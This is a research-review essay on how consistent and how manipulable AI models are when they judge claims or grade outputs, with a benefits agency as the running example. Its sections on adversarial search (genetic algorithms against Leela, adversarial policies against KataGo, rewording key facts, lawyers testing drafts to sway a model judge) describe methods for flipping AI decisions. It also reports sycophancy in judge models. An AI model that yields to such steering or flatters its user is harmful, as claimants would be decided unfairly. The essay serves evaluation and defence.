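A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the score is one minus twice the rate of disagreement between runs. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to 10% disagreement. Using only five runs inflates the score slightly. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but it would average 0.2.

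Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the period. An overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness to disturbances and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

This doesn't show that newer models have become more erratic at tasks the older ones could do. An agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent. If its successor succeeds three times out of five, accuracy rises but the consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues see signs of this on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they reliably failed them. Although this explanation doesn't help someone who has to act on a single answer, it means that consistency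 may be improving later than accuracy rather than stalling.

To test rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals. The latest models generally showed modest improvements on this measure. Paraphrasing had little effect on most leading models on τ-bench, but it caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA, where a small misreading can lead the agent to run a different search.

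The ratio of accuracies is a poor measure of flips. If rewording breaks ten tasks and fixes ten others, accuracy stays the same and the agent gets a perfect robustness score, even though 20 outcomes changed. With only 26 tasks, an agent that never flipped on τ-bench could still have a true flip rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence.

### Models that apply a written standard

Developers now use language models to grade the output of other models. A grader reads a text, applies a written standard and returns a verdict, much as a caseworker does.

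In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grader applies a rule the same way when other rules surround it. They had six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, each judge 500 conversations between a user and an AI system, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. In one condition, the model received a single rule to apply, along with any rules cited in it and any general rules on interpretation. In the other, it received all 57 rules and gave a verdict on each.

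When models judged a rule as part of the full set instead of alone, the rate at which they found violations changed significantly for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules, depending on the model. Almost all of these changes were decreases. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI system replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it judged that rule alone, but it found no violation of any rule when it judged the full set.

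An official could run into the same effect without noticing. She might ask a model whether the warehouse worker had good cause to resign, or she might paste in the whole chapter of eligibility rules and ask whether the claim breaks any of them. If the result of this experiment holds for benefits rules, the model will find fewer grounds for refusal when she asks the second way.

Liao and colleagues also checked whether each model's verdict on the whole ruleset matched its verdicts on the separate rules, counting the ruleset as broken if any rule was broken. The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of this increase occurs because asking about more rules creates more chances for error. If a model wrongly flags each rule 1% of the time when asked about it alone, then asking about all 57 will produce at least one false alarm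 in 44% of conversations. The rule-by-rule comparison is stronger evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

It is harder to tell whether these flips are errors than it is with a repeated file, because lawyers also read a provision in light of the provisions around it. Liao and colleagues accept that this can be right, but they object that the models' answers don't mention it and that it softens rules the drafters meant to be absolute. Making the models go through every rule in turn reduced the inconsistency for three models and increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5.

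In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, at temperature 1. Yagubyan reports a mean flip rate of 13.6%, but defines the term differently, as the share of runs that went against the majority verdict for that question. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict at least once on 21 of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 19. On the typical question, only 4% to 6% of runs went against the majority, while a few questions came close to an even split.

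Yagubyan shuffled which answer came first, so the text varied between runs. Some of the flips may reflect a preference for the first or second position instead of run-to-run instability. The pairs were also close by design, with the models' own scores averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 for the two sides. As with the split appeals, testing near ties produces many flips.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, presents software that generates such tests automatically. The team tried it on four graders and four benchmarks. For three of the benchmarks, the software changed blank lines, spacing and indentation, paraphrased the text, or made it longer or shorter without changing its content. On all but one benchmark, the graders did worst on the layout changes, which don't alter the wording. They were more consistent when the answer was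 yes or no than when they had to mark school essays from 1 to 6.

The layout result matters to a benefits agency because text copied from a scanned form or an email often has stray spaces and broken lines. But Dev and colleagues used only about ten items per test, so a grader that got all ten right could still fail on up to 26% of such items at 95% confidence. They also compared each grade with the expected grade rather than with the grader's own grade for the original text, so a grader that was wrong both times would fail the test without having changed its grade.

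### Whether the two versions really ask the same thing

A defender of the models could object that the experiments' own methods cause some of the flips, because the software may misread an answer or the rewording may change what the question means.

In one example of misreading, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often reached one grade in its reasoning on a benchmark but entered another, and Dev and colleagues replaced it with a different model. An agency whose software reads only the final field would still act on the wrong grade, so I would count this as a system failure even if the reasoning was sound.

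In other studies, misread responses explain little of the variation in models' answers. Purushothama and colleagues read all 1,242 responses from one of their larger models and found 14 in which the text might not match the option the model picked. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, a legal expert read pairs of full analyses and confirmed that they favored opposite parties.

The objection about meaning is stronger, and researchers disagree about which rewordings are fair. Purushothama and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that the models' answers varied considerably. They point out that some of those paraphrases changed the wording substantially, and say they wrote fixed templates for their own study to keep the content as constant as possible.

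Templates have their own weakness, because they can produce questions that are logically equivalent but harder to answer. The researchers acknowledge that "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" would confuse many people. "No" in reply to "Is John not covered?" is also ambiguous, because it can mean "No, he isn't". All nine forms agreed in only 0.4% of combinations, but without the four that caused the most trouble, the remaining five agreed in 33%. The choice of forms therefore strongly affected the result, though two-thirds of combinations still contained a flip even with the smaller set.

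Rabanser and colleagues relied on instructing GPT-4o to keep every piece of information in its paraphrases. Their software discarded outputs of fewer than ten characters, but the protocol has no step in which a person checks the paraphrases. In one of their published examples, the original customer says that he will have three checked bags. The paraphrased customer says "I'll have a few bags with me", three in total, but doesn't mention checking them in. An agent could reasonably book no checked bags for him and would then fail the task. This example comes from a stronger paraphrasing setting than the one behind their main results, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in both settings.

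Dev and colleagues had people review the rewritten texts and accept, edit or reject them. The reviewers changed nothing for three of the benchmarks. For the fourth, where the software had to plant violations in long records of an agent's work, they edited 14 of 16 texts. Human review is a real improvement on relying on an instruction, but a reviewer who reads two versions side by side and expects them to match may miss a difference that would matter to someone who sees only one.

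The most convincing check would be to give each version to different people and see whether their decisions differ. Purushothama and colleagues had human answers to only one form of the question, and those people could also choose "can't decide", an option the models didn't have. So we don't know how often people's answers would have changed across the nine forms. An agency could run this check on its own claims by having one group of caseworkers decide the originals and another the rewordings. If the two groups' decisions differ as often as the model's do, the rewording is probably the cause.

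A tester also has to separate the effect of wording from run-to-run instability. Suppose the model answers "grant" with probability p on one wording and q on the other. If we run each once, the two answers disagree with probability:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the average disagreement between two runs of the same wording, and the second is the disagreement added by the rewording. If p is 90% and q is 70%, the answers disagree 34% of the time, but 30 of those 34 percentage points would appear without any rewording. A tester can measure both parts by running each version at least twice.

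None of these objections applies when a model changes its answer to identical text, and they barely apply when the change is caused by extra spaces or by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes". They apply most to free paraphrases that no one has checked.

### From chosen questions to an ordinary caseload

The researchers chose split appeals, near ties, disputed insurance terms and benchmark tasks rather than drawing cases at random from court or agency files. In most of the rewording tests, a program or a template supplied the new wording. These designs are good for showing that a kind of flip exists, comparing models on the same questions and identifying what triggers flips, but the flip rates don't carry over to a caseload.

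Suppose 2% of the agency's 20,000 yearly claims are as finely balanced as the split appeals, and its model is unstable on 43% of those, as GPT-4o was. That gives 172 unstable claims a year. If the model is also unstable on 1% of the easy claims, that adds another 196 and more than doubles the number of people affected. The agency can't learn from an experiment that contains only hard questions whether the rate on easy claims is 1%, 0.01% or zero.

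To find out, the agency would have to draw claims at random, including easy ones, and run each more than once. For rewordings, it could use texts its work already produces, such as two caseworkers' summaries of the same interview or two interpreters' translations of the same statement, after checking that both versions contain the same facts. The resulting flip rate would apply to claims written by people who weren't trying to change the model's answer.

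## Experiments that search for failures deliberately

Someone who wants a model to fail will choose inputs likely to make it fail. Fluri and colleagues tested a chess program and a legal classifier with both random inputs and inputs chosen to cause failures, so their results show how much the choice matters. They also tested two of OpenAI's language models from early 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, but without a targeted search. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones.

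### Chess positions that must be equal

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that plays better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). Only castling and pawns, which move in one direction, depend on the board's orientation. If there are no pawns and neither king can castle, rotating or reflecting the board can't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same.

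The researchers generated 200,000 such positions at random, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest change in Leela's rating. This change exceeded 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and 0.5 for 0.09%. They also checked 400,000 positions from master-level games in other ways. For example, a rating should barely change when the program plays the move it considers best. In one of these games, Leela recommended a rook move for Black, but its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after the move, which gave White a chance to checkmate.

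The targeted search used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best ones so far. It started with 1,000 random positions and scored each by how much Leela's rating changed when the board was turned 180 degrees. It then selected high scorers, swapped pieces between pairs of them, made small random changes, and scored the results. It restarted with new random positions every 20 generations until it had examined 50,000 positions in total. The search required only Leela's ratings, not access to the program's internals.

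The table shows the share of positions whose rating changed by more than each amount. Leela searched 1,600 nodes per position, or about 1,600 possible continuations.

| Method | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic, first run | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Genetic, second run | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
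| Genetic, third run | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

The genetic search found fewer small discrepancies than random testing but more large ones. Fluri and colleagues report up to nine times as many failures, which matches the last column of the first run. The second run found about twenty times as many. Both ratios are rough, because 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only about five.

The random test seems to have had an advantage, since it could count the worst of seven transformations while the genetic search tried only one. That may explain why the search found fewer small discrepancies, and it suggests that a comparison with equal numbers of transformations would favour the search more. But positions bred from the same parents resemble each other, so a hundred large failures might be variations on a few. The search's percentages also don't estimate how common failures are among chess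 positions, and they would change with a longer or better search.

Giving Leela eight times as many search nodes made it stronger, but reduced its failures on recommended moves by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Researchers have since applied symmetry checks to language models, using chess positions in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) and Go problems in *TsuGO* (2026). *Beyond Accuracy* points out that commercial interfaces hide the internal calculations that many attacks rely on. The genetic search shows that an attacker can also make progress by trial and error.

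### Rewording the fact that carries the most weight

The legal classifier in Fluri and colleagues' study is a small language model that reads the facts of a case and predicts whether a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It gives each fact a weight, and it was right on about 82% of test cases. For the random test, the researchers took 500 cases, picked ten facts in each, and had GPT-3.5-turbo reword each fact three ways. They swapped in one reworded fact at a time. The classifier's decision flipped only in some cases where its predicted probability of a violation was already close to 50%.

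They then reworded only the fact with the highest weight, again in three ways. This flipped the decision in 50% of the cases where the classifier had predicted no violation, and in 7% of those where it had predicted one. Going by the published accuracy figures, the classifier predicts a violation in about three-quarters of cases. If the 500 cases were typical, the targeted rewordings flipped the decision in about 18% of them.

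Most of these flips would help the applicant, the person suing the state, so the applicant's lawyer would have much more to gain from rewording the key fact than the government's lawyer would. One possible explanation is that the classifier leans towards "violation" on unfamiliar wording, since that is its more common answer.

The researchers chose which fact to reword, but GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the new versions without seeing how the classifier responded. Someone who kept trying new wordings would presumably flip the classifier's decision in more cases, and wouldn't need to see its weights. In a case with 30 facts, testing three rewordings of each would take 90 queries, and the results would show which facts affect the decision most.

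### Bail and forecasting checks without a search

In their bail experiment, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo short descriptions of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether to release each one. They then created ten altered versions of each record, five slightly worse and five slightly better, for example by changing the number of past crimes, and asked again. At temperature 0, the model's answer changed in the wrong direction for 78 suspects (5%).

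The paper's main text describes all 78 as denials that the model changed when the record got worse. Its appendix shows that the count also includes moves to "undecided" and approvals that the model withdrew when the record improved. A worse record changed the decision from denial to release for only three suspects, and a better one changed it from release to denial for seven. Three in 1,560 is 0.2%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.5% if the suspects were a random sample.

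Nobody optimised the altered records to cause failures, so these figures belong with the results of random tests. Each description also contained only seven details, such as age and charge, while a real bail file contains far more that could affect a model's output.

The forecasting checks also involved no search, but they found many more failures. Fluri and colleagues counted a strong violation when a model's answers missed the required relation by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On sets of four wordings of the same question, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations 31% of the time and GPT-4 12.5%. When GPT-3.5-turbo received one wording four times, randomness alone produced strong violations 6% of the time. The hardest check used Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, to equal the probability of B given A, times the probability of A. GPT-3.5-turbo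 failed it on 69% of question sets and GPT-4 on 59%.

The researchers then tried to fix one kind of failure by telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and consider both together. Strong violations between a question and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule rose from 59% to 69%. Each increase amounts to only five question sets and could be due to chance. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5, the instruction reduced both paraphrase and Bayes' rule violations. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it reduced violations of Bayes' rule but increased those between paraphrases. Only violations between a question and its opposite became rarer for both models at both temperatures.

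### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go programs provide a more thorough test of whether repairs hold up against a new search for failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo. It could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and read the output, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

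The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers added a hard-coded rule to prevent this and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting stronger than the best human players. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

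The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. More calculation only partly protected KataGo. When it examined ten million continuations per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before the adversary revealed it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without a computer's help. The search takes a lot of computing power, but it has to succeed only once. If an employer's representative found wording that reliably got claims refused, other employers could copy it without repeating the search.

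KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence and two others:

- **Training on known attacks.** Further training against the repaired KataGo brought the adversary's win rate from 0% back up to 92%. Against a stronger KataGo network from May 2024, another new adversary won 56% of games, even when KataGo calculated far ahead.
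- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing budget, won 81% of games. It won only 4% when the defender calculated further ahead.
- **A different type of neural network.** The researchers built a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's. It lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it.

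These results date from 2024, and later programs may be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, so a repair can seem more effective than it is. A vendor who fixes a reported failure and then repeats the original attack will probably see that attack fail, but someone may still find a new one.

A litigant has less freedom than the Go adversary did, because an agency can limit who queries its model and how often. The adversary could practise against an exact copy of KataGo for as long as its computing budget lasted. But KataGo's developers can tell from a lost game that something went wrong, while a benefits agency may never learn that it refused a claim because of how the employer's lawyer phrased the objection.

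### Advocates of differing skill

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much the quality of advocacy affects a model acting as judge. The researchers used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acting as advocates, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The researchers then tested 20 judge set-ups, which included several models at two reasoning settings. Each judge received the facts and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates.

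Because the researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, a judge that ignored the quality of the argument should favour each advocate about half the time. For a pair of advocates with m₁ and m₂ wins in n trials, the persuadability score is:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The score is 0 if the advocates win equally often, 0.25 if one wins 75% of the time, and 0.5 if one always wins. Twice the score is the minimum share of disputes in which a different party would win if the advocates traded sides. For example, an advocate who wins 75% of the time overall must be able to win from either side in at least half of the disputes.

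Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Chance inflates these averages somewhat because the formula ignores which advocate is ahead, so a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04. All 20 set-ups were still persuadable to a statistically significant degree.

The table shows five of them. The first column of figures gives the better advocate's win rate in the most one-sided pairing. The others show how often the verdict changed when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, and how often it changed when they gave the judge a single argument against the verdict it had reached without any arguments.

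| Judge | Better advocate wins | Order reversed | One-sided argument | One-sided argument, with the judge's first answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

*Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last three columns, because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available.

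With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the better advocate won 73% of the time, so swapping the advocates would change the winning party in at least 46% of these disputes. With DeepSeek-chat as judge, the figure is about 80%. These effects are large, but the 15 cases were hard enough to divide appeal judges, and the outcome of an easy benefits claim should depend much less on who argues it.

The rest of GPT-5-nano's row suggests that it is not the most independent judge, although it looks that way in the first column. It changed its verdict in 58% of the reversed trials, close to the 50% or so expected from a judge that picked a party at random. It also gave way to most one-sided arguments. Suttle and Lillis conclude that small models like this one can seem hard to persuade because they can't tell which of two competing arguments is stronger. They think the larger models' low scores more likely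 reflect the models' own views.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far easier to persuade when the conversation included its own first answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. So if an official gets the answer "grant", objects and asks the model to reconsider, it may respond more to her disagreement than to her reasons.

Suttle and Lillis also conclude that reversing the order changed more verdicts than run-to-run instability could explain. That seems right for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it received no arguments, it gave its most common answer 97% of the time, so two runs should disagree about 3% to 6% of the time, well below the 18% of verdicts that changed when the order was reversed. The conclusion is less clear for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At its lower reasoning setting, it gave its most common answer 89% of the time, so two runs should disagree 11% to 20% of the time, and reversing the order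 changed 11% of its verdicts. Running each prompt twice in the same order would have given a better comparison.

To find out whether people judge the arguments as the models do, the researchers asked two law graduates which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of a case. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, barely more than the 90 or so expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the judge models did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently rated it least persuasive. The models may be responding to features that these two readers didn't value, but two people who agree barely more often than chance are a poor standard for evaluating the models. The study didn't test how easily the same arguments would sway human judges.

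### When a changed verdict is a fault

Suttle and Lillis start from the principle that a decision-maker must hear both sides and be open to persuasion by either. A hearing would be pointless if no argument could move the judge, but a judge who always sides with the more skilful advocate isn't deciding the case on its merits. Suttle and Lillis don't say how persuadable a decision-maker should be. They regard that as a political question, because it depends on how we want the justice system to treat people who argue badly.

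Why a model changes its answer seems more important than how often it does so. If the employer's lawyer in the benefits case cites a binding decision that the warehouse worker's adviser overlooked, the model should be willing to change its answer, even though a better adviser might have had a reply. A different verdict is a flip if the same arguments merely appear in a different order, because nothing relevant to the decision has changed.

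The right outcome is less clear when two submissions make the same points and one is better written. Clear writing can help any reader see that an argument is sound, but a competent reader should still be able to find a sound argument in a clumsy statement. Many claimants write their own statements, while employers hire lawyers. So in a benefits office, a verdict that depends on writing quality should probably count as a fault.

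Suttle and Lillis tried to separate content from presentation by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If weaker advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should help them catch up. When GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against themselves before four judges, the version with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. But the gap between strong and weak advocates shrank only slightly in most set-ups, and never by a statistically significant amount. Missing points therefore seems to explain only a small part of why the weaker advocates lost. The stronger advocates' remaining advantage could come from style or from better reasoning about the same points, which the experiment didn't separate.

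An agency could investigate a changed verdict by having a clerk reduce both submissions to lists of points, write the lists up in the same plain style, and rerun the model several times. If the verdict usually changes back, the presentation probably caused the change. If it doesn't, a person can check whether the decisive point is legally correct.

The advocates in Suttle and Lillis's study wrote their arguments without seeing how the judges responded, so the study measures skilled advocacy rather than a search for wording that sways the judge. When the employer's lawyer tests several drafts on the model and files one that leads it to refuse the claim, her choice of draft gives the agency no new reason to refuse. If all the drafts make the same points and the others would have led to "grant", the refusal is a fault, however well she writes.

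## Whether the ordinary failure rate predicts the rate under search

Suppose two models each flip on 1% of random rewordings of the agency's claims. With the first model, every claim has a 1% chance of flipping each time someone rewords it. With the second, one claim in 100 flips on every rewording and the other 99 never flip. A test that rewords each claim once would find a flip rate of about 1% for both models. But a lawyer who tries 100 independent rewordings of every claim would flip about 63% of the claims on the first model (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63) and only 1% on the second.

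Let p be one claim's own chance of flipping per rewording. After k independent tries, the share of claims that have flipped at least once is the average, over all claims, of:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p averages r over the caseload, this searched rate can lie anywhere between r and 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. It equals r when each claim either always flips or never flips, and reaches the upper limit when all claims have the same p. For an average of 1%, the searched rate can be anywhere from 1% to 63% with 100 tries, and from 1% to almost 100% with 1,000. The ordinary rate therefore only sets a minimum. How far the searched rate rises above it depends on how the flips are spread across claims and how many tries the searcher can make.

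As with wrong answers, an agency can tell these two models apart by retesting the claims that failed. The result can also fall between the two. If a tenth of claims each have a 10% chance of flipping, about 30 claims in a test of 3,000 would flip, and about three of those would flip again on a retest. A hundred tries on each claim would flip nearly all of the 300 claims in that tenth.

The retest can't detect very small probabilities, though. Suppose the second model's 99 stable claims each had a 0.01% chance of flipping instead of zero. The average rate would rise only from 1% to 1.01%, but 10,000 tries would flip about 64% of claims.

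Real models with similar failure rates on single answers can have very different rates over many runs. In the repeated-run test by Angell and colleagues, Phi-4 looked about as safe as Llama-3.1-8B when each request was run once, giving three harmful answers to Llama's five. After 10,000 runs per request, Phi-4 had given at least one harmful answer to 27% of the requests, and Llama-3.1-8B to 74%. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest failure probabilities among queries instead of the average because much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries most likely to fail.

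All of these attempts are unguided. Someone can exceed the upper limit by using the model's answers to choose the next attempt, as the genetic search did for large failures in chess, or by knowing which fact carries the most weight, as in the human-rights cases.

### From random noise to the nearest error

For image classifiers, a simple formula connects random failures to what a guided search can find. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied how far a picture is from the nearest version that a classifier gets wrong. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, and random noise adds a small amount to each, drawn from a bell curve with spread s. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and a share m of the noisy copies falls on the wrong side. The nearest error then lies at distance:

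d = −s × Φ⁻¹(m)

Here Φ⁻¹(m) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share m of the area to its left. For m = 1% it is −2.33, so noise with a spread of 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23 from the original. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, from the original. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change less than a twentieth the size of typical noise.

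The gap arises because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. Random noise is spread over 3,072 directions, while an attacker can put the whole change into that one. Even a much lower error rate under noise adds little protection against such an attack. If the rate fell from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error would only about double, from 2.33s to 4.75s.

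Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several neural networks. For each picture, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and then searched for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. But for a picture of a panda, the formula predicted the nearest "miniature poodle" error at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at only 0.024.

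The boundary does not have to be flat. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of −s × Φ⁻¹(m) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. It does not guarantee that the clean original is that close to an error.

This is consistent with the two-model example, because m is the error rate on noisy copies of one picture, not an average over many pictures. If a classifier never errs on noisy copies of a picture, the formula doesn't predict an error near that picture, however badly the classifier does on others.

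### From pictures to words

A similar result exists for text, with the number of changed words in place of distance. Suppose each text has n words, each chosen at random and independently of the others, and a model errs on a share m of these texts. For any text, let D be the fewest words someone must change to reach a text on which the model errs. Changing one word changes D by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard theorem in probability, therefore implies that the chance that D is at least t below its average is at most exp(−2t²/n), and the same limit applies above the average.

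D is zero for the texts on which the model errs, and these make up a share m. If A is the average of D, then m ≤ exp(−2A²/n), which gives:

A ≤ √(n ln(1/m)/2)

With 700 words and an error rate of 0.1%, the average distance from a text to the nearest error is at most 49 changed words. By the other half of the theorem, no more than 5% of texts can exceed the average distance by more than √(n ln(20)/2), or 32 words. So at least 95% of texts are within about 82 changed words of an error (the sum before rounding). As with pictures, this bound grows slowly as the error rate falls, reaching 102 words at one error in a million.

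This result assumes that the words in a file are chosen independently. That isn't true of a benefits agency's real files, so the conclusion may not hold for them. Suppose a model errs on every file in Spanish and on no others, and one file in 1,000 is in Spanish. Its error rate is 0.1%, but someone would have to replace nearly every word of an English file to cause an error.

The theorem also allows any word to change, including "resigned" to "retired" or "20 hours" to "40". Far fewer than 82 such changes could turn the warehouse worker's file into a different claim that deserves a different decision. The model may be wrong about that claim, but its mistake wouldn't count as a flipped decision on hers. Ford and colleagues could assume that a picture of a panda with added noise still shows a panda, but no limit on the number of changed words guarantees that a legal file still describes the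 same claim.

We can try to repair this by allowing only changes that keep the meaning. Suppose the worker's file has 40 places where the writer picks at random between two synonyms. That makes about a trillion versions of the same claim. If the model errs on 0.1% of them, then by the same calculation, 95% of versions are within about 20 synonym changes of an error. But two versions picked at random differ in about 20 places anyway, so we learn almost nothing from the theorem.

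The lawyer wouldn't need the theorem anyway. If 0.1% of the versions of this one file produce the wrong decision, about 3,000 random tries give her a 95% chance of finding one. If none of them do, searching among the synonyms won't help her.

An experiment with images suggests that the errors a search finds depend heavily on whether its inputs must be realistic. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used a controlled image task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. A classifier's ordinary errors lay near that boundary, on pictures that people also found hard. An unrestricted search found errors almost everywhere, including obvious mistakes. When they restricted the search to realistic pictures, it found 90% fewer errors, and the remaining ones tended to lie near the true boundary.

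A lawyer's drafts have to look like ordinary filings, so the restricted search is the closer comparison. If the result carried over to language models, a search among honest rewordings would mostly change the outcome of claims that were already borderline. But the result comes from one artificial task, and experiments on language models only partly support it.

### Surface edits and changes of viewpoint

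*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) examines which kinds of change alter a model's judgment, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models chose among five verdicts, such as blaming the narrator, the other party or nobody.

A fifth model then edited the posts in three ways. Some edits were superficial, removing a minor sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant remark. Others retold the story in a neutral first or third person. The rest added one persuasive line, such as a claim that the narrator's friends agreed with him. The researchers counted a flip when a model's verdict on the edited post differed from its most common verdict in three runs of the original. In a separate test on 100 unedited posts, they moved the instructions from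 the user's message to the system prompt.

| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive line | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 19% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.5% |

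Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effects of surface edits fall largely within the models' noise floor, the 4% to 13% of posts on which three identical runs disagreed. But three runs have more chances to disagree than a single run on an edited post has to flip the verdict. If a model gives a second verdict on a small share q of runs, three runs disagree about 3q of the time, while a single new run differs from the usual verdict about q of the time. On posts where a model varies between two verdicts, repetition alone should cause between a third and two-thirds as many flips as the first column suggests.

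That comes to roughly 3% to 6% over all four models, so the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits probably includes a small real effect. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, which flipped on 7.3% of surface edits even though its three runs disagreed on only 3.9% of posts. Some of the effect may come from edits that changed more than intended. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts, and one marked unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8, although both judged that every post kept its core conflict.

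Retelling the story from another point of view had a much larger effect, changing 24.3% of verdicts. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Caseworkers in a benefits office make this kind of change every day, when they turn "I quit because they cut my hours" into "the claimant states that she resigned". A model could pass a test with typos and stray sentences and still be unreliable on caseworkers' summaries.

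The 24.3% may overstate the effect of viewpoint because the researchers adapted their instructions to each format. Just moving the instructions flipped 22.5% of verdicts on unedited posts. An agency that changes its prompt template should therefore repeat its tests, even if the new template contains the same rules.

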